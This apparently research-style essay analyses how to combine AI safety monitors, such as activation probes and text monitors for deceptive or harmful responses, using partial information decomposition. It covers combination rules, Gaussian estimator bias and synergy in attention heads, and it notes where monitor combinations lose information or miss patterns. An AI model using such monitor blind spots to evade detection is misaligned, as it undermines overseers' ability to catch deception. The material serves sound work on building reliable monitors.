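A score can even be useful when it has no relationship to the label. Venkatesh and colleagues include a case in which one source is pure noise but shares that noise with the other source. With *d*₂ = 0, the formula becomes *d*′² = *d*₁²/(1 − *r*²). If a probe has a separation of 2 and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with such a source, combining the two would raise the separation to 3.33 and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99. The noise source might measure only the length of a response. Its own AUROC would be 0.5, so a developer who chose monitors by their individual AUROCs would discard it.

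These results depend on the assumption that the error correlation is the same in both classes. The gastric-emptying study found that linear combinations become less effective as the two groups' covariances diverge. If neither score separated the classes on its own, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9 among deceptive responses and −0.9 among honest ones, every weighted sum would have an AUROC of 0.5. A developer who checked whether the two scores had the same sign would still classify 86% of responses correctly.

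### Why the whole gain counts as synergy

If half of the responses are deceptive, the probe in the table provides 0.49 bits and the text monitor 0.32. The best weighted sum keeps all the information in the pair, because under these assumptions it is the log odds that a response is deceptive. Together the monitors provide 0.64 bits when their correlation is 0, 0.49 when it is 0.75 and 0.60 when it is 0.95, so the joint gains are 0.15, 0 and 0.12 bits.

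The minimum-synergy decomposition counts none of this gain as unique information from the text monitor, because the probe's score S is enough to construct a score with exactly the same relationship to the label as the text monitor's score T. Multiplying S by 0.75 reduces its separation to 1.5 and its standard deviation to 0.75. Adding independent normal noise with a variance of 0.4375 then restores the standard deviation to 1.

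| Error correlation | Redundant | Unique to probe | Unique to text monitor | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.12 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the text monitor behaves exactly like the imitation, so it adds nothing to the probe. At any other correlation, the imitation matches the text monitor's relationship to the label but not its relationship to the probe, on which the gain depends.

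The word "synergy" can mislead here. When errors are independent, the gain comes only from averaging two noisy measurements of the same thing. Venkatesh and colleagues also classify this benefit as synergy in a similar example with two equally good sources. It has little in common with exclusive-or, where neither source is useful alone. The decomposition also puts averaging and noise cancellation in the same column. The sign of the weaker score's weight is a better guide, since a positive weight means the score provides supporting evidence and a negative weight means it removes noise.

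Kolchinsky (2026) works out his own definition for Gaussian variables in *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order*. Synergy under that definition always equals synergy under the minimum-synergy decomposition, so the 0.15 bits would still count as synergy.

The text monitor's zero unique information has a clear meaning in terms of decision problems, but the probe's 0.17 bits are harder to interpret. *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) points out that the theory explains only whether unique information is zero and gives no operational meaning to its size.

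### Two specialists and the choice of label

Developers often build a separate detector for each kind of harm. Suppose a quarter of a model's responses help with fraud, another quarter help with malware, and the rest are harmless. One detector flags all the fraud and nothing else, and another does the same for malware.

Suppose the label is either harmful or harmless. Each detector flags half of the harmful responses and none of the harmless ones, so a flag means the response is harmful, and without a flag the odds are 2 to 1 that it is harmless. Each detector alone therefore provides 0.311 bits about the label, and together they provide the full 1 bit. Because both detectors have the same relationship to this label, neither has unique information, and the decomposition gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.689 bits of synergy.

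Someone who could use only one of the two detectors, and who cared only whether responses were harmful, would have no reason to prefer either, even though the two never flag the same response.

Now let the label have three values: harmless, fraud and malware. Its entropy is 1.5 bits. Each detector provides 0.811 bits, and the two together provide all 1.5. This label determines both verdicts, so the synergy is zero. The redundancy equals the mutual information between the two detectors, which is 0.123 bits because a flag from one guarantees that the other has not flagged. The remaining information is unique to one detector or the other.

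| Label | Each alone | Together | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | 0.311 | 1.000 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.689 |
| Harmless, fraud or malware | 0.811 | 1.500 | 0.123 | 0.689 | 0 |

The detectors and their responses are the same for both labels, and the second detector adds the same joint gain of 0.689 bits. Only the classification of that gain changes, from pure synergy to pure unique information.

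The MMI rule would call it synergy both times, because it considers only the amounts of information.

Merging fraud and malware into one category raised the redundancy from 0.123 to 0.311 bits, even though the coarser label contains less information. In *On extractable shared information*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) proved that merging categories must sometimes increase redundancy if unique information is zero exactly when one source can imitate the other. The minimum-synergy decomposition has this property, so the result applies to it.

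Rauh and colleagues also constructed an alternative, which sets the redundancy to the largest value that any merging of the label's categories would produce. Applied to the minimum-synergy redundancy for the two specialists and the three-valued label, it gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits unique to each detector and 0.189 bits of synergy. This alternative loses the imitation property, and with it the connection to decisions. Rauh and colleagues do not insist that the original behaviour is a defect. Merging categories singles out one aspect of the label, and two sources may share information about that aspect while sharing little about the whole.

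It makes sense for a developer to choose the label that matches the action the system takes. The two-valued label is appropriate if the system blocks every harmful response in the same way, and the three-valued label is appropriate if it sends fraud and malware to different teams. A statement that two monitors are "mostly redundant" or "highly synergistic" is incomplete without the label, even if it includes the definition of redundancy or synergy.

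### Relevance and two kinds of dependence

Machine-learning researchers tried to measure useful differences between classifiers long before anyone applied these ideas to monitors. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) examined ten statistics and noted that diversity had no generally accepted definition. Some of the statistics compare classifiers in pairs, for instance by counting how often both fail. Others, such as the entropy of the votes, use the whole group.

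Brown (2009), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Multiple Classifier Systems*, derived a measure from mutual information instead of inventing one. For two classifiers, his expansion is

I(Y; S, T) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; T) − I(S; T) + I(S; T | Y).

The first two terms are the relevance of each classifier. I(S; T) is the dependence between the classifiers when the label is unknown, and I(S; T | Y) is the dependence that remains once the label is known. Brown calls I(S; T) "redundancy", but it differs from redundancy in partial information decomposition because it includes shared noise unrelated to the label. The last two terms together equal minus the co-information, so the expansion, like the co-information itself, gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy.

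The following table applies it to pairs of yes/no monitors. The first three rows use the invented monitors that are right 80% of the time, and the last row uses the specialists with the harmful/harmless label.

| Pair | Total relevance | Dependence, label unknown | Dependence, label known | Joint information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.556 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.460 |
| Exact copies | 0.556 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
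| Same catches, different false alarms | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.397 | 0.675 |
| Fraud and malware specialists | 0.623 | 0.123 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Surprisingly, the dependence given the label enters with a plus sign. Developers usually want monitors whose errors are unrelated, which would make this term zero. But the specialists have half a bit of it because exactly one of them flags each harmful response, and a combiner can use that pattern. The copies have even more, but their overall dependence, which is subtracted, is larger still and cancels all the benefit of the second copy.

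Two monitors' dependence given the label and their dependence without it usually move together, so a developer cannot increase one alone. In the Gaussian example, raising the error correlation from 0 to 0.75 adds 0.60 bits of dependence given the label but 0.75 bits without it, so the pair's information about the label falls by 0.15 bits.

Rame and Cord (2021) took what looks like the opposite position in *DICE*, a method for training ensembles of image classifiers. They treated dependence given the label as harmful, because two networks might both react to an irrelevant detail, such as something in the background, and then fail on the same picture. They trained a third network to tell whether two sets of features came from one picture or from two pictures of the same class, and then trained the classifiers to make this impossible. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes,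 five networks trained this way matched seven trained independently.

Rame and Cord's result conflicts with Brown's less than it appears to. Brown's expansion measures the information available to an ideal combiner, while Rame and Cord average their networks' predictions, and averaging cannot subtract shared noise. Their networks also have the same architecture and should be about equally accurate. In the Gaussian formula, positive error correlation never helps when the scores are equally good. A probe and a text monitor can differ much more in quality, so Rame and Cord's advice may be wrong for them.

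With more than two classifiers, Brown's expansion has terms for every subset of them, and pairwise statistics capture only part of the total. *Multi-information Ensemble Diversity* (Zhou and Li, 2010) simplifies the expansion by using multi-information, which measures all the dependence within a group at once. The joint information is then the total relevance, minus the group's multi-information, plus its multi-information given the label.

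Brown used the pairwise terms to compare two ways of building ensembles on breast-cancer data. AdaBoost trains each new classifier with more emphasis on examples earlier ones got wrong. Bagging trains each classifier on a random resample of the data. As AdaBoost added classifiers, they became less relevant individually, but the dependence between them fell enough to compensate. The dependence given the label hardly changed. Bagging had little effect on either kind of dependence, and its test error was higher. The experiment was small and used very simple classifiers, and Brown described it as preliminary.

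### What each combination rule discards

A developer has to turn two monitors' scores into one decision, and the rule for combining them may discard much of the information they jointly carry. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning*, call this the combination loss. It is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing only the final decision, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing every classifier's output.

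Converting the Gaussian probe's score to a yes or no before combining it with the text monitor's output, with the threshold midway between the two means, reduces the probe's information from 0.49 bits to 0.37. This loss is almost as large as the information the text monitor would add if the two monitors' errors were independent.

Two simple rules for combining monitors that give yes/no verdicts are to flag a response if any monitor flags it and to flag it only if all of them do. How useful these rules are depends heavily on which monitors are paired.

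| Pair | Both verdicts kept | One monitor alone | Any flags | All flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.460 | 0.278 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Same catches, different false alarms | 0.675 | 0.278 | 0.125 | 0.610 |
| Fraud and malware specialists | 1.000 | 0.311 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Dangerous request and compliance | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.123 | 0.811 |

The "any flags" rule is perfect for the specialists, while "all flag" never flags anything because the two never flag the same response. The reverse is nearly true for the monitors of dangerous requests and compliance, because only the combination matters. The wrong rule can make two monitors less informative than one. Each of the monitors with different false alarms provides 0.278 bits alone, but together they provide only 0.125 bits under "any flags", because that rule adds up their false alarms without catching anything new.

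Two rules for combining monitors can also keep the same amount of information but make very different errors. When the monitors' errors are independent, "any flags" and "all flag" both keep 0.332 bits. "Any flags" catches 48 of 50 deceptive responses and falsely flags 18 of 50 honest ones, while "all flag" catches 32 and falsely flags 2. Few developers would consider the two rules equally good, even though they score the same on mutual information.

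Majority voting needs at least three monitors to be useful. With two, the developer must break ties, and tossing a coin is equivalent to picking one of the monitors at random, which loses the entire joint gain. Three monitors that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, together provide 0.594 bits. Their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time and retains 0.518 bits. The rest is lost because the verdict is the same for a unanimous vote, which is right 64 times out of 65, as for a 2–1 vote, which is right 4 times out of 5. Keeping the number of flags instead of the majority verdict would preserve that information.

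Voting discards more information when the monitors differ in quality. Morishita and colleagues illustrate this with five invented classifiers, one of which is always right. On one example, three weaker classifiers outvote it, so the vote is wrong. A weighted vote that favours the best classifier would give the correct answer.

Averaging scores keeps the information about confidence that voting discards, but it fixes the weights in advance. For the Gaussian monitors, it performs almost as well as the best weighting when errors are independent. When errors are more correlated, it can do worse than the probe alone, because it gives both scores positive weight even when the other monitor's score should be ignored or subtracted.

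A combiner trained on labelled examples can learn both, but a linear one such as logistic regression can't always rank the patterns of verdicts correctly. In the earlier example of two monitors with the same catches and different false alarms, the chance of deception is 100% if both flag, 25% if neither does and zero if exactly one does. The correct ranking, from most to least suspicious, is therefore two flags, no flags, one flag. No weighted sum can produce this ranking, because putting one flag below none requires a negative weight on each flag, which would put two flags at the bottom. A small decision tree or a table with one entry for each pattern of verdicts can produce it.

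#### How much the rule matters in practice

Morishita and colleagues tested 16 ensembles on eight language tasks. Each ensemble had 15 fine-tuned language models, produced in one of four ways and combined by voting or by one of three trained combiners. When the models had the same architecture and differed only in random seed, voting reduced the error rate by 9.6% relative to the best single model, and logistic regression reduced it by 10.1%. When the models came from five different architectures, voting reduced it by only 6.5%, but logistic regression reduced it by 11.9%, the best result. The mixed group's models were less accurate and overlapped less, so the group needed a combiner that gave more weight to the better ones. Logistic regression matched or beat the more complicated combiners.

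The paper also compared error rates with theoretical bounds. A bound based only on relevance and dependence correlated weakly with the ensembles' actual performance (−0.238). Including combination loss and tightening the bound raised the correlation to 0.984. This high correlation is unsurprising, because by the paper's own definitions, relevance minus redundancy minus combination loss equals the mutual information between the final verdict and the label, which should track the error rate. The first bound's failure is more instructive, because it shows the problem with ignoring combination loss: the bound has the same value for the same 15 models whether a developer combines them well or badly.

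By the paper's estimates, the outputs of the 15 models together contained more than twice as much information as those of the best single model, but the best combiner's verdicts contained only about 11% more than that model's. The joint estimate is probably too high, because counts are sparse with so many models. The gap still suggests that a measured joint gain is an upper limit on the gain from a simple combining rule.

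A gain in bits may also leave accuracy unchanged. With two 80%-accurate monitors and independent errors, the second adds 0.182 bits, but no rule for combining them can raise accuracy above 80%. When the monitors agree, the second doesn't change the verdict, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Brown gives general bounds that connect the remaining uncertainty to the lowest possible error rate. For the 0.539 bits that remain here, the bounds put that rate between 12% and 27%, and its true value is 20%. The developer can still use the extra information to decide which verdicts to trust. The monitors agree on 68% of responses and are wrong about only one in 17 of those, so the developer can act on them automatically and send the other 32% to a human reviewer.

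## How Gaussian estimates and small samples mislead

The joint gains worked out so far come from invented monitors with known error rates. A developer with real monitors must estimate the probabilities from a set of labelled examples. The minimum-synergy decomposition also requires a search over joint distributions. That search is easy for two yes/no verdicts, but for activations the number of free parameters grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Venkatesh and colleagues, who wanted to analyse recordings from mouse brains, calculated that earlier methods for discrete data could handle only about four neurons in total.

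### Searching only Gaussian distributions

Their method treats the label and both sources as jointly Gaussian. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely, and only the covariances affect its mutual information:

I(Y; S) = ½ log₂(det Σ_Y × det Σ_S / det Σ_YS).

Here Σ_S is the covariance matrix of S, Σ_YS is the covariance matrix of the label and S together, and det is the determinant, which for a covariance matrix measures how widely the distribution spreads. If the label and the source are single numbers with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

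The minimum-synergy definition fixes each source's relationship to the label, so the algorithm can change only the covariances between the two sources, S and T. If S has *a* dimensions and T has *b*, there are *a* × *b* of these covariances. The algorithm adjusts them in small steps to minimize the joint information. After each step, it corrects them if they no longer form a valid covariance matrix. Synergy is the actual joint information minus this minimum.

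With two single-number scores, the search can adjust only the error correlation. For the earlier probe and text monitor, with separations of 2 and 1.5, it would arrive at a correlation of 0.75.

### Tests on known answers, spike counts and mice

Venkatesh and colleagues first tested the method on examples with known answers. For a Gaussian label that is a single number, the physicist Adam Barrett had shown that the minimum-synergy decomposition gives the same result as the MMI rule. The minimum-synergy definition is additive, so independent examples can be combined into a larger one whose answer is also known. On a two-dimensional example, the method's error stayed below 10⁻⁷ bits, while the MMI rule and another definition could be off by more than 0.1 bits. Venkatesh and colleagues then doubled the system repeatedly, up to 1,024 dimensions each for the label and the sources. Every part of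 the decomposition should double each time, and did so with relative errors below one in a million. These tests used the true covariances, so they checked the search but not the estimation of covariances from samples.

A simulation of neurons with Poisson-distributed spike counts tested the Gaussian method on non-Gaussian data. Its results agreed closely with those of an estimator for discrete data. The simulation had a million samples and only four variables, so sampling error was negligible and the comparison tested only the Gaussian assumption.

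A harder version of the test replaced 30% of the values with zeros at random, which gave each variable two peaks. The method then estimated the amounts in bits poorly, although its estimates of each part's share of the total were more accurate. The same problem could arise in monitoring, because the distribution of a yes/no label is just two peaks.

The real recordings came from mice that watched flashing pictures and earned water by licking when the picture changed. Venkatesh and colleagues measured how much redundant information two higher visual areas had about activity in the primary visual cortex. This redundancy was greater after the picture changed than after it repeated, and it lasted slightly longer.

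Many mice had more neurons in each area than trials, so the analysis reduced each area to 20 principal components, the directions in which its activity varied most. The difference remained with 10 components, with as many components as each mouse's data allowed, and with equal numbers of trials in the two conditions. A comparison like this is more trustworthy than any single estimate in bits, because errors that affect both conditions equally tend to cancel.

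Venkatesh and colleagues name two main limitations. They correct for small samples with a heuristic, and their estimates are technically bounds, because a search restricted to Gaussian distributions might miss a non-Gaussian one with lower joint information. In that case, the method would overstate unique information and understate redundancy and synergy.

Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues have since removed the second limitation for Gaussian data in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*. They proved that if each source is jointly Gaussian with the label, a Gaussian distribution always achieves the minimum. This is because the Gaussian distribution leaves the most uncertainty about the label among all distributions with the same means and covariances, and it also satisfies the constraints of the search. The proof does not cover yes/no labels.

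### Yes/no labels

A yes/no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, but the Gaussian formula for mutual information has no upper limit. If half of all responses are deceptive and a score has separation *d*′, the formula gives ½ log₂(1 + *d*′²/4) bits. The next table compares this with the true value when the score is normally distributed within each class.

| Separation | AUROC | True information | Gaussian estimate |
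|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.91 | 1.16 |

The Gaussian estimate is accurate for mediocre monitors but too high for excellent ones. The error in the joint gain can be larger. For two monitors that each have a separation of 3 and make independent errors, the true joint gain is 0.17 bits, but the formula gives 0.38.

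When the monitors also give yes/no verdicts, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. This table applies the formula to the exact covariances of the earlier pairs, so none of the error comes from sampling.

| Pair | One alone, true | One alone, Gaussian | Joint gain, true | Joint gain, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.182 | 0.222 |
| Same catches, different false alarms | 0.278 | 0.322 | 0.397 | 0.109 |
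| Dangerous request and compliance | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Fraud and malware specialists | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.689 | infinite |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

The formula gives an infinite gain for the two specialists because their flags add up exactly to the harmful/harmless label, and a perfect linear relationship between Gaussian variables carries infinite information. It gives zero for exclusive-or because neither coin is correlated with the label or with the other coin, so the covariances are the same as for three unrelated variables.

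The first two rows are more worrying in practice because their estimates look plausible. The formula ranks the monitors with independent errors above those with different false alarms, but the second pair's true gain is more than twice the first's. Covariances cannot represent the second pair's pattern, in which a flag from only one monitor is less suspicious than no flag from either.

Graded scores can have the same problem. In the earlier example, the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 among deceptive responses and −0.9 among honest ones. These correlations cancel in the full set and the Gaussian estimate is zero, although comparing the scores' signs would provide 0.41 bits about whether a response is deceptive.

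#### Why one monitor never has unique information

Barrett's result, which provided the known answers for the tests, is a drawback for monitoring. A label such as deceptive or honest is a single number. Once the method treats it as Gaussian, the minimum-synergy decomposition becomes the MMI rule, under which the weaker source never has unique information. The search then adds nothing to three ordinary mutual informations. Changing the definition may not help. *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions* (Milzman and Lyzinski, 2021) reports that Barrett showed that a large class of definitions reduce to the MMI rule for three Gaussian variables.

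The earlier pair of detectors has 0.189 bits of unique information each and no synergy, but the Gaussian method would give 0.21 bits of synergy and no unique information. If a study finds synergy but no unique information between two monitors, that result may therefore be an artifact of the estimator.

### Joint gains from pure noise

Small samples cause a different error, which remains even when everything is perfectly Gaussian. Suppose a model's activations have D dimensions and are completely unrelated to the label. A linear fit with D adjustable weights will still match part of the label by chance. With *n* examples, it explains on average D/(*n* − 1) of the label's variance. A plug-in estimate, which treats the sample covariances as if they were the true ones, turns this accidental fit into about

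½ ln((*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 − D))

nats of information, where one nat is 1.44 bits. The true amount is zero.

The next table applies this to two layers of 4,096 dimensions each, a common size for models with about eight billion parameters.

| Examples | One layer (bits) | Both layers (bits) | False joint gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.38 | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| 20,001 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
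| 100,001 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

With 10,001 examples, the two layers appear to provide more information than a yes/no label can contain. The decomposition would report about 0.38 bits of redundancy and 0.85 bits of synergy, so pure noise would look like a strongly synergistic pair. With fewer than 8,194 examples, the fit to both layers is perfect and the estimate is infinite.

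The false gain exceeds the information from either layer because the bias grows faster as the number of dimensions approaches the number of examples. But even with a million examples, when the bias is tiny, the second layer appears to add as much information as the first provides alone.

Repeating the experiment with fresh data would not reveal the mistake because, by the same statistical theory, the estimate for both layers varies by only about 0.02 bits from one sample of 10,001 to another. The bootstrap measures uncertainty by repeatedly drawing examples from the sample with replacement. It fails here because each draw of 10,001 contains only about 6,300 different examples, fewer than the 8,192 dimensions, which makes every estimate infinite.

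#### Correcting the bias

Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix and Optimal Estimation*, worked out the bias in the logarithm of a sample covariance matrix's determinant. For *d* dimensions it is approximately

ln(1 − 1/*n*) + ln(1 − 2/*n*) + … + ln(1 − *d*/*n*).

A Gaussian variable's entropy contains half of this logarithm, so the bias of its estimate is half the sum. Mutual information is the label's entropy plus the activations' entropy, minus their joint entropy. The sums for these three entropies have 1, D and D + 1 terms, and nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves the formula above for unrelated activations. So for Gaussian data, the bias is the same whether or not the label and the activations are related.

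Venkatesh and colleagues cite this result, but their formula for the entropy bias omits the factor of ½ in both the preprint and the published paper. With 100 examples and ten dimensions each for the label and the two sources, their formula would subtract 3.4 bits from the joint information instead of 1.7. Their bias-corrected estimates came close to the true values in simulations, so the mistake is probably in the printed equation, not their code. Anyone implementing the correction from the paper should restore the ½.

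Even the right formula gives only the biases of the three mutual informations, not how much bias belongs to each part of the decomposition. Venkatesh and colleagues assume that the sum of the redundant and unique parts is inflated by the same percentage as the joint information, and they adjust the result if a part would become negative. In simulations with 10 and 20 dimensions and between 100 and 1,000 samples, this correction usually brought the estimates closer to the truth. It worked less well when both sources had mostly unique information, because it removed too much from the unique parts and too little from redundancy and synergy.

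Cai and colleagues proved that no method, however ingenious, can make the error in a high-dimensional Gaussian entropy estimate shrink toward zero unless the number of examples grows faster than the number of dimensions. Doubling the data whenever the model's width doubles is therefore not enough. The formula also assumes independent examples. Tokens in one response resemble each other, so a developer who treats each token as an example has far fewer independent examples than tokens.

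Reducing the dimensions first is a more practical solution. With 20 principal components per layer and 10,001 examples, the false gain falls to about 0.001 bits. But principal components are the directions of greatest variation, and information about deception might lie in a direction with little variation. A small gain would then be weak evidence about the full layers.

#### Two scores instead of two layers

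A developer can also reduce each layer to a single probe score. With 10,001 examples and an unrelated label, the bias for one score is about 0.00007 bits, and the second score adds the same amount. The bias is this small only if the developer trains the probes on other examples. A least-squares probe scored on its own training data reproduces the accidental fit in full, so each of the two layers would again seem to provide 0.38 bits. Together, the two scores would seem to provide about 0.63 bits, a false gain of 0.25 bits over one score, even though the estimate uses only two numbers per example.

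Sorting scores into bins also brings back some bias. If a developer divides each of two scores into ten ranges and counts how often each of the 100 combinations occurs among 1,000 examples, the estimate will show a joint gain of about 0.065 bits even when the label is unrelated to the scores. With yes/no verdicts, there are only four combinations and the false gain is about 0.001 bits.

Probe scores reflect only the information that the probes extract from the activations. If a second probe's scores add nothing to the first's, its layer may still contain new information that the probe failed to extract. For someone deciding which monitors to run, what the scores add usually matters more than what the activations contain.

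### Estimators without the Gaussian assumption

Several recent methods avoid or relax the assumption that the original data are Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues' Flow-PID uses normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can be reversed exactly. It trains one for the label and one for each source, so that each transformed source is approximately jointly Gaussian with the transformed label. Reversible transformations preserve mutual information, so the Gaussian search can then run on the transformed data.

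Zhao and colleagues tested this by distorting Gaussian data with known reversible functions. In their largest example, the first source had 1.01 bits of unique information and the second had none. Venkatesh and colleagues' method, given a million distorted samples, assigned none to the first and 1.97 bits to the second. Flow-PID attributed unique information to the right source but estimated only 0.36 bits. It also underestimated the redundancy, at 4.34 bits instead of 5.71.

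Flows are less suitable for yes/no labels, because no reversible function can turn two values into a bell curve. On a synthetic dataset with discrete labels and 0.56 bits of pure synergy, Flow-PID estimated 0.30 bits of synergy and 0.12 bits of redundancy. BATCH, an older neural estimator, estimated 0.15 bits of synergy. Zhao and colleagues also applied both methods to MUStARD, a collection of video clips labeled sarcastic or not sarcastic. Flow-PID's four parts for sound and text add up to 1.88 bits, nearly twice the one-bit maximum for such a label, while BATCH's add up to 0.53 bits.

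Zhao and colleagues regard the higher totals as an advantage of Flow-PID, arguing that models often reach 75% accuracy on datasets where BATCH estimates less than half a bit of information. But 75% accuracy on a balanced yes/no label requires only 0.19 bits.

BATCH suits monitoring better in one respect, because it is designed for a finite set of labels. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, used it to study how 26 models combine pictures and text when answering multiple-choice questions. They trained BATCH's networks on three quarters of each dataset and calculated the decomposition on the rest, which protects against the kind of overfitting described above. Their label was the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. A study of monitors would need the true label instead. Zhao and colleagues' synthetic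 test also suggests that BATCH might miss much of the synergy.

Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, estimate probabilities from the distances between neighbouring data points, without assuming the distribution's shape. Their results are not comparable with those of the minimum-synergy decomposition because they define redundancy by what two observers both know, which allows parts of the decomposition to be negative. Their formulation requires continuous variables.

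Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) extend the Gaussian approach with explicit formulas for more than two sources. These formulas would suit larger ensembles, but they use the paper's own definitions and keep the Gaussian assumption. None of these methods has solved the case that matters most for monitoring, which has thousands of activation dimensions and a yes/no label.

### A sounder test of the joint gain

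A developer can estimate the joint gain without a decomposition or a Gaussian assumption by applying Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing to the monitors' scores. One combiner uses only the best monitor's score, and a second uses both scores. A combiner's log loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. The estimated gain, in bits, is the first combiner's average log loss minus the second's, measured on examples held out from both combiners and all the probes.

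On new data, an accidental fit makes predictions worse, so overfitting normally pushes this estimate down. The plug-in estimate errs upwards.

Tests on held-out data can still exaggerate the benefit of a second monitor. If the single-monitor combiner is badly calibrated, adding a second score can appear to help only because the larger combiner corrects the calibration. Both combiners should therefore have the same form and be tuned equally carefully. The developer should also choose the best single monitor before looking at the test examples, and keep each conversation and its near-copies on the same side of the train-test split.

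A linear combiner will miss exclusive-or and the pattern of different false alarms, so at least one combiner should be nonlinear, such as a small decision tree. If the nonlinear combiner does much better than logistic regression, the monitors interact in a way that a weighted sum can't use.

Three controls help to separate a real gain from an artefact. Each repeats the full procedure with one change.

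| Change | Expected joint gain | What a larger gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels before training anything | Zero or slightly negative | Leakage between training and test data, or estimation bias |
| Shuffle the second monitor's scores among examples | Zero or slightly negative | A larger combiner helps even without new information |
| Replace the second monitor with a retrained copy of the first | Small | The first probe is noisy, and averaging copies improves it |

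The plug-in estimate for the two 4,096-dimension layers would fail the first control, because it would show about 0.85 bits of joint gain even when the labels are shuffled.

The retrained copy is the most demanding comparison. A copy trained with a new random seed may add some information, because averaging two noisy probes improves on either one. If a text monitor adds no more than the copy does, the developer has no evidence that any gain comes from reading text specifically. Changing the seed has almost no effect on a logistic-regression probe, however, because its training problem has a single best solution, so the developer should train the copy on a different sample of the training conversations.

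The last step is to put an interval around the gain. The developer can keep the trained models fixed, resample the test conversations many times and recalculate the difference in log loss each time. Both combiners must use the same resampled conversations, so that difficult cases affect them equally. Duplicated examples do no harm here because, unlike the bootstrap on raw activations, this method does not refit anything. The interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of test cases. Repeating the training on new samples would show how much the probes vary.

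The invented pair with independent errors has a true gain of 0.182 bits. If half of the test responses are deceptive, 100 responses would typically give a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.32 bits, and 1,000 would narrow it to about 0.14 to 0.23. A test set with only 37 deceptive transcripts, like Zhang and colleagues', would leave much more doubt about how the monitors behave on deceptive transcripts, which matter most, however many honest ones it included.

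## Synergy measured inside language models

In 2026, several research groups applied partial information decomposition to the internals of language models. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues made the boldest claims, in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026). They took their method from studies of the human brain. Those studies had found more synergy in regions linked to complex thought and more redundancy in sensory and motor regions, and the group asked whether language models have a similar division.

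### How the study ranked attention heads

An attention head is a unit within a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing about emotional situations. The model wrote a 100-token response to each prompt, and at every token the researchers recorded the size of each head's output vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead measured experts, subnetworks that the model switches on only for some tokens.

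They then compared heads in pairs using integrated information decomposition, a method from Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. Instead of a separate label, the target is the pair's own next state. If X and Y are the sizes of two heads' outputs, the method decomposes

I(X_t, Y_t ; X_{t+1}, Y_{t+1}),

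which is what the two current sizes reveal about the two next ones. Information can be redundant, unique to either head or synergistic at the current token, and it can be any of these again at the next token, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 parts. The study used only two of them. Persistent redundancy is redundant at both tokens, and persistent synergy is synergistic at both.

Each head's score was its average over all its partners. The researchers ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other. The result only compares heads with each other, so some heads would come out as the most synergistic even if every pair in the model had more redundancy than synergy in bits.

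### Middle layers, training and damage

The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers and the most redundant ones in the early and late layers. This held for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and for the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. In checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a small open model, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

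Three experiments tested whether these heads matter. In one, the researchers switched heads off and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the probabilities more than switching heads off in random order.

In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the attention heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

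The last experiment trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half gave higher MATH scores than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the more redundant half (by about 5.0), with five runs per condition. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in a model, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. But the two kinds of training also used different datasets, and the experiment covered only one small model and one subject.

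Layer depth is a possible confound in all three experiments. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model. Damage to the middle layers might be worse for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

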